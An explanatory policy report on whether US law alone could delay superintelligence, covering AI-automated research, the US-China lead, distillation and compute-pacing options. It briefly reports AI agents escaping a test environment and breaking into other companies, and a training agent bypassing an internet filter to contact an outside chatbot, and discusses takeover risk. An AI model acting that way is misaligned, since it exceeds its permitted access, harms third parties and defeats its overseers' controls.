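# Delaying superintelligence by US law without an international treaty

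## What would it mean to delay superintelligence by national law?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, though bills define the term in their own ways. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies, the leading ones American, are working towards it, and many of their employees now want governments to be able to slow the work down. To delay superintelligence by national law, one country acting alone would have to restrict what companies under its jurisdiction may do, so that the world's first such system appears later than it otherwise would. A law that slows American companies would not count as a delay in this sense if someone else built superintelligence just as soon. Some American lawmakers want to go further than delay and have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

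AI developers depend on compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. They use some of it for training, in which they run enormous amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until it has the abilities they want. They use some for inference, which is running the finished model, either for outside customers (external inference) or for the company's own researchers. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, including those a company uses only in-house. In-house use is growing fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI that its internal coding inference grew a hundredfold as a share of its research compute in six months.

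That growth is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this to matter most during takeoff, the time between two milestones defined in its paper *How to pace the US frontier*. The first is the Automated Coder, AI that fully automates software engineering. A company has reached it when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is very nearly the definition of superintelligence given above, so superintelligence would arrive at about the time takeoff ends.

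### Delay before takeoff and delay during it

AI Futures uses "pacing" to mean deliberately changing the date at which AI above some capability level is developed. How far a rule moves that date can depend heavily on when it applies. For example, a rule that halves the speed of research would add three years if it covered what would otherwise have been the last three years before the Automated Coder, but only eighteen months if it covered a takeoff that would otherwise have lasted eighteen months.

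Delay is easier to achieve early, but it is also less useful then. AI Futures model a fixed limit on research compute and find that most of the time gained falls at relatively low capability levels, which they call the opposite of what they want. Late in takeoff, going too fast is more dangerous, and much smarter AIs are available to help with safety research. Nick, a commenter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, used to think slowing down was pointless because a year's pause at GPT-2 (a 2019 model) would have changed nothing. After watching AI agents speed up the best safety researchers he knows, he now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome.

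A government that waits for the valuable months may miss them. AI Futures points out that companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that the Automated Coder has arrived. Pacing early also gives officials practice. The group's members agree on aggressive pacing from roughly the Automated Coder onwards, but they disagree about pacing today, which some think is clearly good and others think is neutral or weakly good.

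Strong AI self-improvement would also make it riskier to hold back. Cunningham and colleagues expect that small gaps in technical skill between developers could become large gaps in power during a rapid acceleration. A leading developer that pauses just before the acceleration therefore risks more than one that pauses years earlier.

### How much of AI research is automated

Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. That evidence is patchy and comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

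Anthropic released an index that rates its own research and development work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. At AL4, where AI "leads", a model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the grading. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Vlădescu (2026) reports in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* that one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents for about 15,000 pieces of work, a second examined how staff had done them, and a third scored the AI's contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D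 work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

OpenAI, which uses different measures, reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. OpenAI does not expect research to speed up in proportion to agent hours. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

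The nearest thing to an outside check comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, which had access to Anthropic's staff and unreleased results from August to October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic was by then progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to using AI in research, also with wide uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

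Does a doubling of pace mean that the process now feeds itself? Cunningham and colleagues think not yet. They ask when AI would keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or more compute, and derive a condition with three factors:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a one-percent change in another. The first is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

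The actual figure comes from comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out, in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Anthropic engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. A rate of 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

The paper acknowledges that its calculation is rough and treats the fourfold figure as very likely too high, which would put the true return further below the threshold. But the 9% figure is an average over a period in which the return was rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. METR's result is compatible with this, because a company can double its pace with AI help and still depend on a growing supply of chips and people. As long as it does, a law can target that supply.

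### When it might arrive

AI Futures staff have median forecasts for the Automated Coder ranging from 2027 to 2030. With the eighteen-month takeoff they use as an example, superintelligence would arrive between about 2028 and 2032. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Vlădescu reports that he has since moved towards 2027. OpenAI has a target, rather than a forecast, of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark and OpenAI see evidence that outsiders do not, but Anthropic and OpenAI also raise money on the promise of rapid progress.

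Cunningham and colleagues describe several bottlenecks that could slow AI progress. New algorithms may help only in ever larger training runs, and more AI researchers may be of little use without more compute for experiments. Good data or easy improvements may run out, and economic growth may be too slow to keep paying for it all. They also cite a METR survey from August 2025 on whether effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave that a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave it 8%. Those answers predate most of the company figures above, and they concern an acceleration, not superintelligence itself. Still, if the bottlenecks do slow progress, superintelligence could come well after the early 2030s, and lawmakers would have time to fix a badly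 drafted national law. If progress is fast, a law passed in 2027 might take effect with takeoff already under way.

### Why anyone would want a delay, and what they would be getting

The technical reason for delay is that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement, its own goal, with systems that remain aligned, meaning that they do what people intend. Institutions are also slow to adapt. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace itself to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The models could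 also be stolen. AI Futures thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state's hackers, so a sprint to superhuman AI could end with China holding the same models shortly afterwards.

The main objection is that a delay postpones the benefits along with the dangers. OpenAI expect automated research to make advanced intelligence cheap enough for people worldwide to benefit, and to help with safety, since an automated researcher can also work on alignment. For people who hope that AI will cure diseases, each year of delay means deaths that AI might have prevented. How those deaths weigh against the benefit of delay depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and estimates vary widely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation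 and those who put the chance above 90%.

Both supporters and opponents tend to fail to distinguish three aims: slowing American companies, postponing the first superintelligence anywhere, and lowering the risk when it comes. A law can succeed almost completely at slowing American companies and still barely postpone superintelligence.

In a hypothetical case, Alder, a US company, is on course to build superintelligence in June 2030, and Birch, a company in another country, in August 2030. Congress passes a law that delays Alder by two years, to June 2032, as the drafters intended. Birch still builds superintelligence in August 2030, so the law delays the world's first superintelligence by only two months.

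More generally, suppose the law delays the leader by *d* months, the follower is *g* months behind, and losing access to the leader's work slows the follower by *s* months. The law then delays the first superintelligence by *d* or *g* + *s* months, whichever is smaller. Birch worked independently, so *s* was zero. If Birch had relied on copying Alder's models and lost ten months without them, the same law would have delayed the first superintelligence by a year. *s* can also be negative if Alder's engineers and investors move to Birch. If it were below minus two months, the law would bring the date forward.

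Delaying superintelligence doesn't always make it safer. If Birch is the more careless company, the outcome may be worse despite the two-month delay. A delay may also do little to reduce risk if nobody does any safety research during it. Conversely, a company that withdraws a misbehaving model, or chooses a safer design over a more efficient one, lowers the risk even if superintelligence arrives at almost the same time. AI Futures, who favour pacing, call the pace of progress "an imperfect proxy" for what they care about.

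### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter under this title. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and there were 1,224 by the time Mowshowitz reprinted the letter. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Nearly half of the signatories were from Anthropic, and xAI was notably absent.

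The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for a slowdown. Soares thought the wording much too soft. Others saw the beginnings of international tyranny in the proposal. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, suggested that the effort could start with just the United States and China.

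That still makes two countries, and the signatories did not say what one of them could do alone. Within days, *America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, took up the question. It argued that if Chinese developers advance largely by training on the outputs of American models, slowing those models might slow everyone without a treaty, but it called this speculation, without much empirical grounding. AI Futures had just published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which an international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. After the letter, AI Futures drew up proposals for the United States to begin alone, based on an estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. In the terms of the invented example, that year is a guess at the real-world value of *g* + *s*.

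## How far ahead is the United States, and how much does China draw on its work?

According to the Epoch Capabilities Index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. That average is a raw lead, meaning how long ago American developers reached the capability that Chinese developers have now. It corresponds to *g* in the earlier example.

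That comparison covers models up to December 2025. Newer estimates of the lag range from about four to nine months, partly because they test different skills. Many of them compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing the two countries, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 index points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills in October.

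The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow cyber tasks it performed like an Anthropic model from February, a lag of four months, and on longer simulated attacks it performed like one from the previous November, a lag of seven. AISI's earlier tests had found lags of six to ten months. The seven-month figure may be more relevant here, since automating AI research also requires models to sustain long pieces of work. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a broader suite of benchmarks in April and found DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, about eight months behind.

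The gap may have widened since. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could reach nine months, compared with Mozilla's September estimate of three to six. At the time, the best American model scored 65 on a widely used index from Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47. But the index had just changed its method in a way that put Chinese models at a slight disadvantage, and the nine-month figure is a press estimate, not a measurement.

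All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but a race to superintelligence depends on the models inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the American lead, though the figure is its author's personal estimate. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, observes that Chinese companies seem to have begun keeping their best models proprietary. If so, tests of open models would make China look further behind than it is.

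### How American work reaches China

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who ride close behind the leader, where there is less wind. Following American companies can save them effort in several ways, and a law that slowed the American companies would affect some of these more than others.

Research is the most open channel. A paper or blog post can pass on a method, and competitors can learn where to put their effort just from hearing that something works. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies likewise followed OpenAI's o1, the first model to work through problems in long chains of reasoning. Followers also save money by waiting. American companies pay a premium for new training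 datasets and practice environments, which the sellers often offer more widely and far more cheaply some months later.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Much of it is legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The dispute is over distillation without permission. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described an Anthropic report on three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to the report, they used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, mostly on coding. ChinaTalk also describes a later campaign by Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering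 and other long tasks.

Anthropic competes with these companies and itself decided which interactions counted, but there is also evidence from the Chinese side. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) found academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how Chinese developers distil leading models, including without permission. The practice is therefore well established, though it is much less certain how many months it saves.

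The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, whose work ChinaTalk summarises. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and IFP estimates from past trends that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates, partly from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves about 6.5 months, close to the lag Epoch measures. In the terms of the earlier example, *g* would be about seven months and *s* about six and a half, together a little more than the year AI Futures assumed.

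This agreement is not very reassuring. If distillation alone explains the whole difference between 13 months and 6.5, then published research, cheaper data and Chinese ingenuity together explain none of it, which is hard to believe. If unreleased models make the true lead nine months, all the channels together explain only four months. ChinaTalk adds two months for unreleased models and also says that following the leader is probably worth more than 6.5 months. Both could be true only if compute alone would give a lead well above 13 months.

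Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect customers who harvest it. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90–99% less data. OpenAI hired testers to recover hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic still expects attackers to find ways round these defences. Chinese resellers offer access through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' exchanges as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. The defences help least with coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, because a customer still sees each command the model issues and can test whether the resulting program works.

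There is little public evidence that China has stolen model weights, the internal numbers that make up a finished model. Anthropic's essay credits Chinese talent, smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation for China's ability to keep up. It does not list stolen weights, although Anthropic would have strong reason to publicise such a theft. The omission proves little, since a successful spy would leave few public traces. Algorithms are easier to steal than weights because an engineer can memorise an idea.

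Staff move between the two countries, but mostly to the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions six years later. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for experiments. The few who return can still matter, and one of them, Yang Zhilin, runs Moonshot. Qian thinks even a real brain drain would happen too slowly to change much during a period of pacing.

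Chinese companies also develop techniques of their own. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* calls DeepSeek's January 2025 model revolutionary for getting more out of fewer chips. According to mtslive, American laboratories now rely on several techniques that Chinese ones pioneered. ChinaTalk accepts that China has made important efficiency gains, though it argues that American innovations far outnumber them and that companies with more compute can find more improvements because they can run more experiments. This seems right as a general tendency, but even without anything new to copy, China's skilled teams would keep improving their models, though more slowly.

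### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It was by far the largest open-weight model yet and drew dramatic reactions, such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). Moonshot's own results were more modest. It published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the newer Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

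A week after the announcement, the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked K3 to write working attacks exploiting 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

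The testers called these results preliminary, and they cover only cyber skills. Still, they show how far a model can trail in one field while leading in another. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, CFR's Chris McGuire interpreted the joint study as showing a lag of about six months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also gave a median guess of about six months for the model as a whole, with a minimum of four.

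According to McGuire's summary, the White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and of using data obtained by distilling American models. Anthropic had already named Moonshot in its report on distillation, and mtslive thought K3 was "definitely borrowing something from US models", though its evidence was "a few interesting tweets". Mowshowitz calls the model "somewhat distilled". The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weak cyber results. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against misuse, so a company copying them would see few working attacks to learn from. But a shortage of compute could produce the same weakness. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. The public evidence makes some distillation of American models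 likely, but is not enough to show how much it improved K3.

### The gap in chips

A shortage of chips limits Chinese developers more than anything else. The 16-fold American advantage in compute is what remains after including the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Money is one reason for the shortage, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. The other reason is US export controls, which restrict the sale to China of the best American AI chips and the machines for making them.

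China cannot yet fill the gap with its own chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese manufacturers lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian points out that electricity is of little use without chips to run on it.

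Chinese companies have therefore looked for ways round the controls, including smuggling chips and renting access to them abroad. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on American chips in South-East Asia. The controls did not prevent this because they covered the sale of chips, not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

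The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on lending compute to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models because it lacks chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. If this continues, China will fall further behind whether or not Congress slows American companies, and a later American slowdown could last longer before China caught up.

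Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, in Astral Codex Ten, cites IFP projections of the compute that each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and about 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If the government let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China directly, the United States would add only about twice as much.

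Few people expect China to catch up in chips soon. Alexander describes a Chinese plan to match American production in about ten years, and he expects the shortage to end some time in the 2030s. Anthropic believes the gap in compute is growing, and that better enforcement and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It also wants the government to adopt these policies, which would hurt its competitors. The AI Futures Project was less optimistic in an older analysis. It estimated that sanctions made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and it expected the gap in AI to stay the same size. On any of these views, the shortage would last through much of 2028 to 2032, the period in which AI Futures forecasts that superintelligence might arrive.

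### What ordinary safety rules cost

Alexander's main point is that safety rules barely affect this race. He was referring to laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic dangers and report what they find. He estimated that testing would cost a company such as OpenAI $25 million, about 0.1% of the cost of a training run that might be $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total nearer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, which might require outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

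Rohit Krishnan's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published in Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of Alexander's premises but rejects his conclusion. Krishnan argues that the money spent on compliance is a poor measure of the time lost. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, but he thinks they slow the company by far more than 2.5%. He also argues that rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after September 11. He doubts that China is content to follow, because the head of DeepSeek has said he believes in superintelligence and the Chinese government can redirect money very quickly.

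Krishnan is right that a budget share does not measure delay, but he offers only an analogy for how large the delay would be. Alexander's 1% figure already allows for delay, based on what insiders told him. Krishnan's doubt that China depends on American work is less convincing. He was writing about espionage, of which there is little public evidence, but the distillation campaigns suggest that China depends on American work even without espionage.

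Neither of them was pricing a law meant to delay superintelligence. Such a law has to cost far more than 2%, because it fails unless American companies lose months of progress. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a lead should grow with the logarithm of the compute ratio, *R*. IFP's estimate of 13 months for a 16-fold advantage then gives:

lead in months = 13 × log(*R*) ÷ log(16)

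Alexander's 2% would shorten the lead by about three days. A law that halved American compute would shorten it by three and a quarter months, and one that removed nine-tenths would shorten it by almost eleven. These figures leave out any gains China makes by copying, and the formula behind them is drawn from past trends, so it could fail once AI does most of the research. Still, they show that competition with China is not enough reason to reject light rules, and that Alexander's reassurance does not extend to laws that would cause a real delay.

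### Could anyone else take the lead?

Anthropic says China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented companies trying to reach the frontier of AI, and mtslive agrees that no third country has a serious AI sector. The model that France's Mistral released in May 2025 scored about 135 on Epoch's index, 12 points below OpenAI's best model at the time and 4 below a DeepSeek model from that January. Britain has a stronger claim to be the third country, since Epoch lists Google DeepMind as both British and American, but DeepMind's parent company is American.

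Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the chips, memory and machines that American developers depend on, so these countries could help restrict everyone else's compute. None of them has a developer near the frontier. If a third country did overtake a slowed United States within a few years, it would probably be because American companies or engineers had moved there.

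## What would a law have to restrict?

To set American companies back by months, a law would have to restrict the research itself. *How to pace the US frontier* makes the most detailed suggestions, though AI Futures wrote it in about a week and calls it tentative. It offers four options: a temporary halt, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using the newest models for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. AI Futures would start with the halt, which is the easiest to run, and work towards the ceiling, which is the hardest. It would use either the minimum shares or the ban, but not both.

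The economist Gan (2026) expressed these options as equations in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In his scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, research speed rises with the square root of the compute spent on it, and AI at the end of takeoff makes research ten times as fast as AI at the start does. He took the length of takeoff, eighteen months at full speed, from AI Futures. These are all assumptions, but his formulas help compare the options because they give a date for each one.

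### A temporary halt

The government could order companies to stop improving their most capable models, including the ones they use only in-house. AI Futures suggests requiring companies to use their compute only to run models for outside customers, and to leave any spare compute idle. Auditors would then only have to check that the chips weren't used for anything else. AI Futures thinks the government could do this today with almost no preparation, but it sees a halt as a stopgap until there are rules that let training resume.

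A company that expected a halt could generate training data beforehand and use it after the halt ended. During the halt, its engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. A strict halt would also stop any safety research that needs compute, and an exception for safety research would force auditors to decide which research qualifies.

A bigger problem is that chips keep arriving. In Gan's scenario, a company's research capacity doubles every year. If the first year's capacity counts as one unit, an eighteen-month takeoff uses 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83 units. A halt covering the first twelve months loses one unit, but the company makes it up later with more chips. It finishes in month *t*, where:

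2^(*t*/12) = 2^1.5 + 1

This gives *t* ≈ 23, so a twelve-month halt delays the end of takeoff by only about five months. The delay is eight and a half months if the halt begins in month 10, and more than eleven months if it begins in month 17. A halt therefore causes the longest delay when it begins late in takeoff, unless companies buy fewer chips while they cannot train.

Companies have already shown that they can pause training quickly. After the July break-ins, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and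 security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI acted faster after the next incident, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, OpenAI had also announced a pause on other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

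So a company can stop training within days when it wants to. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. The pauses are therefore little evidence about a year-long halt imposed on an unwilling company. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards.

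### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The second option lets research continue with much less compute. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check how the compute was used. AI Futures thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

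Suppose that Alder, the invented American company, has a million chips. If it divides them as Gan assumes an unregulated company would, it uses 500,000 for capability research, 50,000 for safety and 450,000 for customers. Under the rule, it would use 50,000 for capability research, 250,000 for safety and 700,000 for customers. AI Futures assumes that the published safety research would also improve capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research. Alder would then in effect have 100,000 chips on capability research, a fifth of the original number, and by the square-root rule its research would run at 45% of its former speed.

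But Alder's 5% is a share of a growing total. If its total compute doubles every six months, its effective research compute returns to 500,000 chips after fourteen months. Under Gan's formula, takeoff would then end in month 28 instead of month 18. Alder would spend about nine extra months in the lower half of the capability range and less than one extra month in the upper half. This explains AI Futures' finding that a fixed share adds most of its delay early.

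Alder could try to get around the customer share by selling inference to a friendly company that used it to produce training data, and then buying that data. It could also train on records of what its customers did. AI Futures proposes that companies agree not to do either. A company could label capability research as safety research, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference because many projects mix the two.

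AI Futures proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. But researchers may avoid using the company's real production code if they have to publish it, which would make their safety work less relevant. AI Futures would therefore start with a 5% share for safety compute, let companies keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement produced safety progress without much capability progress.

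Companies may also struggle to find enough customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites one frontier company's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. That company would have to raise the share spent on serving customers from 27% or less to 70%, and might have to cut its prices sharply to do so.

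### Older models for AI research

Under the third option, companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train and sell newer models. Auditors would examine what the newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. A company might disguise research as ordinary software work, or misuse any exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring. AI Futures would like such exceptions but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to cheat.

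How much the rule slows research depends on how much models improve in nine months. In Gan's scenario, introducing the rule nine months into takeoff would at first slow research by about a third. By the end of takeoff, when models are most capable, it would slow research by 85%, because models improve far more in the last nine months than in the first nine. If AI contributes little to AI research, the rule would slow companies little, so AI Futures hopes that people who doubt recursive self-improvement might accept it.

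The public would also get new models before the companies used them for research, and AI systems would take longer to become able to sabotage research or pass their own goals on to their successors. But a nine-month lag may be too short to cause a long delay, because Gan needed a lag of 21 months to make any capability milestone arrive a full year late.

### A ceiling on risk

All these rules slow research whether or not it is dangerous. AI Futures would ideally have the law limit the danger itself. The government would appoint outside assessors and give them the same access as employees at each frontier company. They would estimate the risk that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit, for example 1% a month.

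The 1% comes from a hypothetical case in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of takeover and good regulation reduces it to about 40%. Spread over three companies and eighteen months, 40% comes to about 1% per company per month. If the rule stretched takeoff to thirty months, the monthly limit would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. Both figures are far higher than other industries allow. AI Futures points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

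A risk ceiling slows progress mostly near the end of takeoff. In Gan's scenario, a company developing at full speed stays below a ceiling of about 1.6% until month 13 of 18. It can then comply either by slowing down or by making its systems safer.

The obvious way for a company to get around the ceiling is to persuade the assessors that the risk is low. There is no record of past takeovers to check their estimates against, and METR's risk report on the companies contains no numerical estimates. A hostile government could also pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked. This would be harder to hide if the rule were based on shares of compute.

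The length of the delay that the ceiling would cause is also hard to predict. Without any safety research, Gan's final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as his ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. If safety research were half as productive as he assumes, the total would be 34 months, longer than the 30 months he allows for an 18-month takeoff and a year's delay. In his simulations, a ceiling that causes a 12-month delay under his central assumption causes a 25-month delay if safety research is half as productive, and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as productive. A rule that fixes shares of compute would instead fix the delay and leave the risk uncertain.

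### Why not just limit training?

A ban on training runs above a certain size looks simpler than any of these options, and lawmakers already use training size to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing thresholds and found none that attached a duty to inference.

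Better algorithms steadily weaken a training limit. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Meanwhile, companies' training compute has roughly quadrupled each year. At the low estimate, the two together multiply effective compute by twelve. If a law froze training compute, the threefold gain from algorithms would remain:

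log(3) ÷ log(12) ≈ 0.44

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress under a freeze would continue at 44% of its old speed, or 75% with the sixtyfold estimate. These figures assume that algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which Cunningham and colleagues list as a weakness in the data. If some improvements only work at large scale, a freeze would slow progress more.

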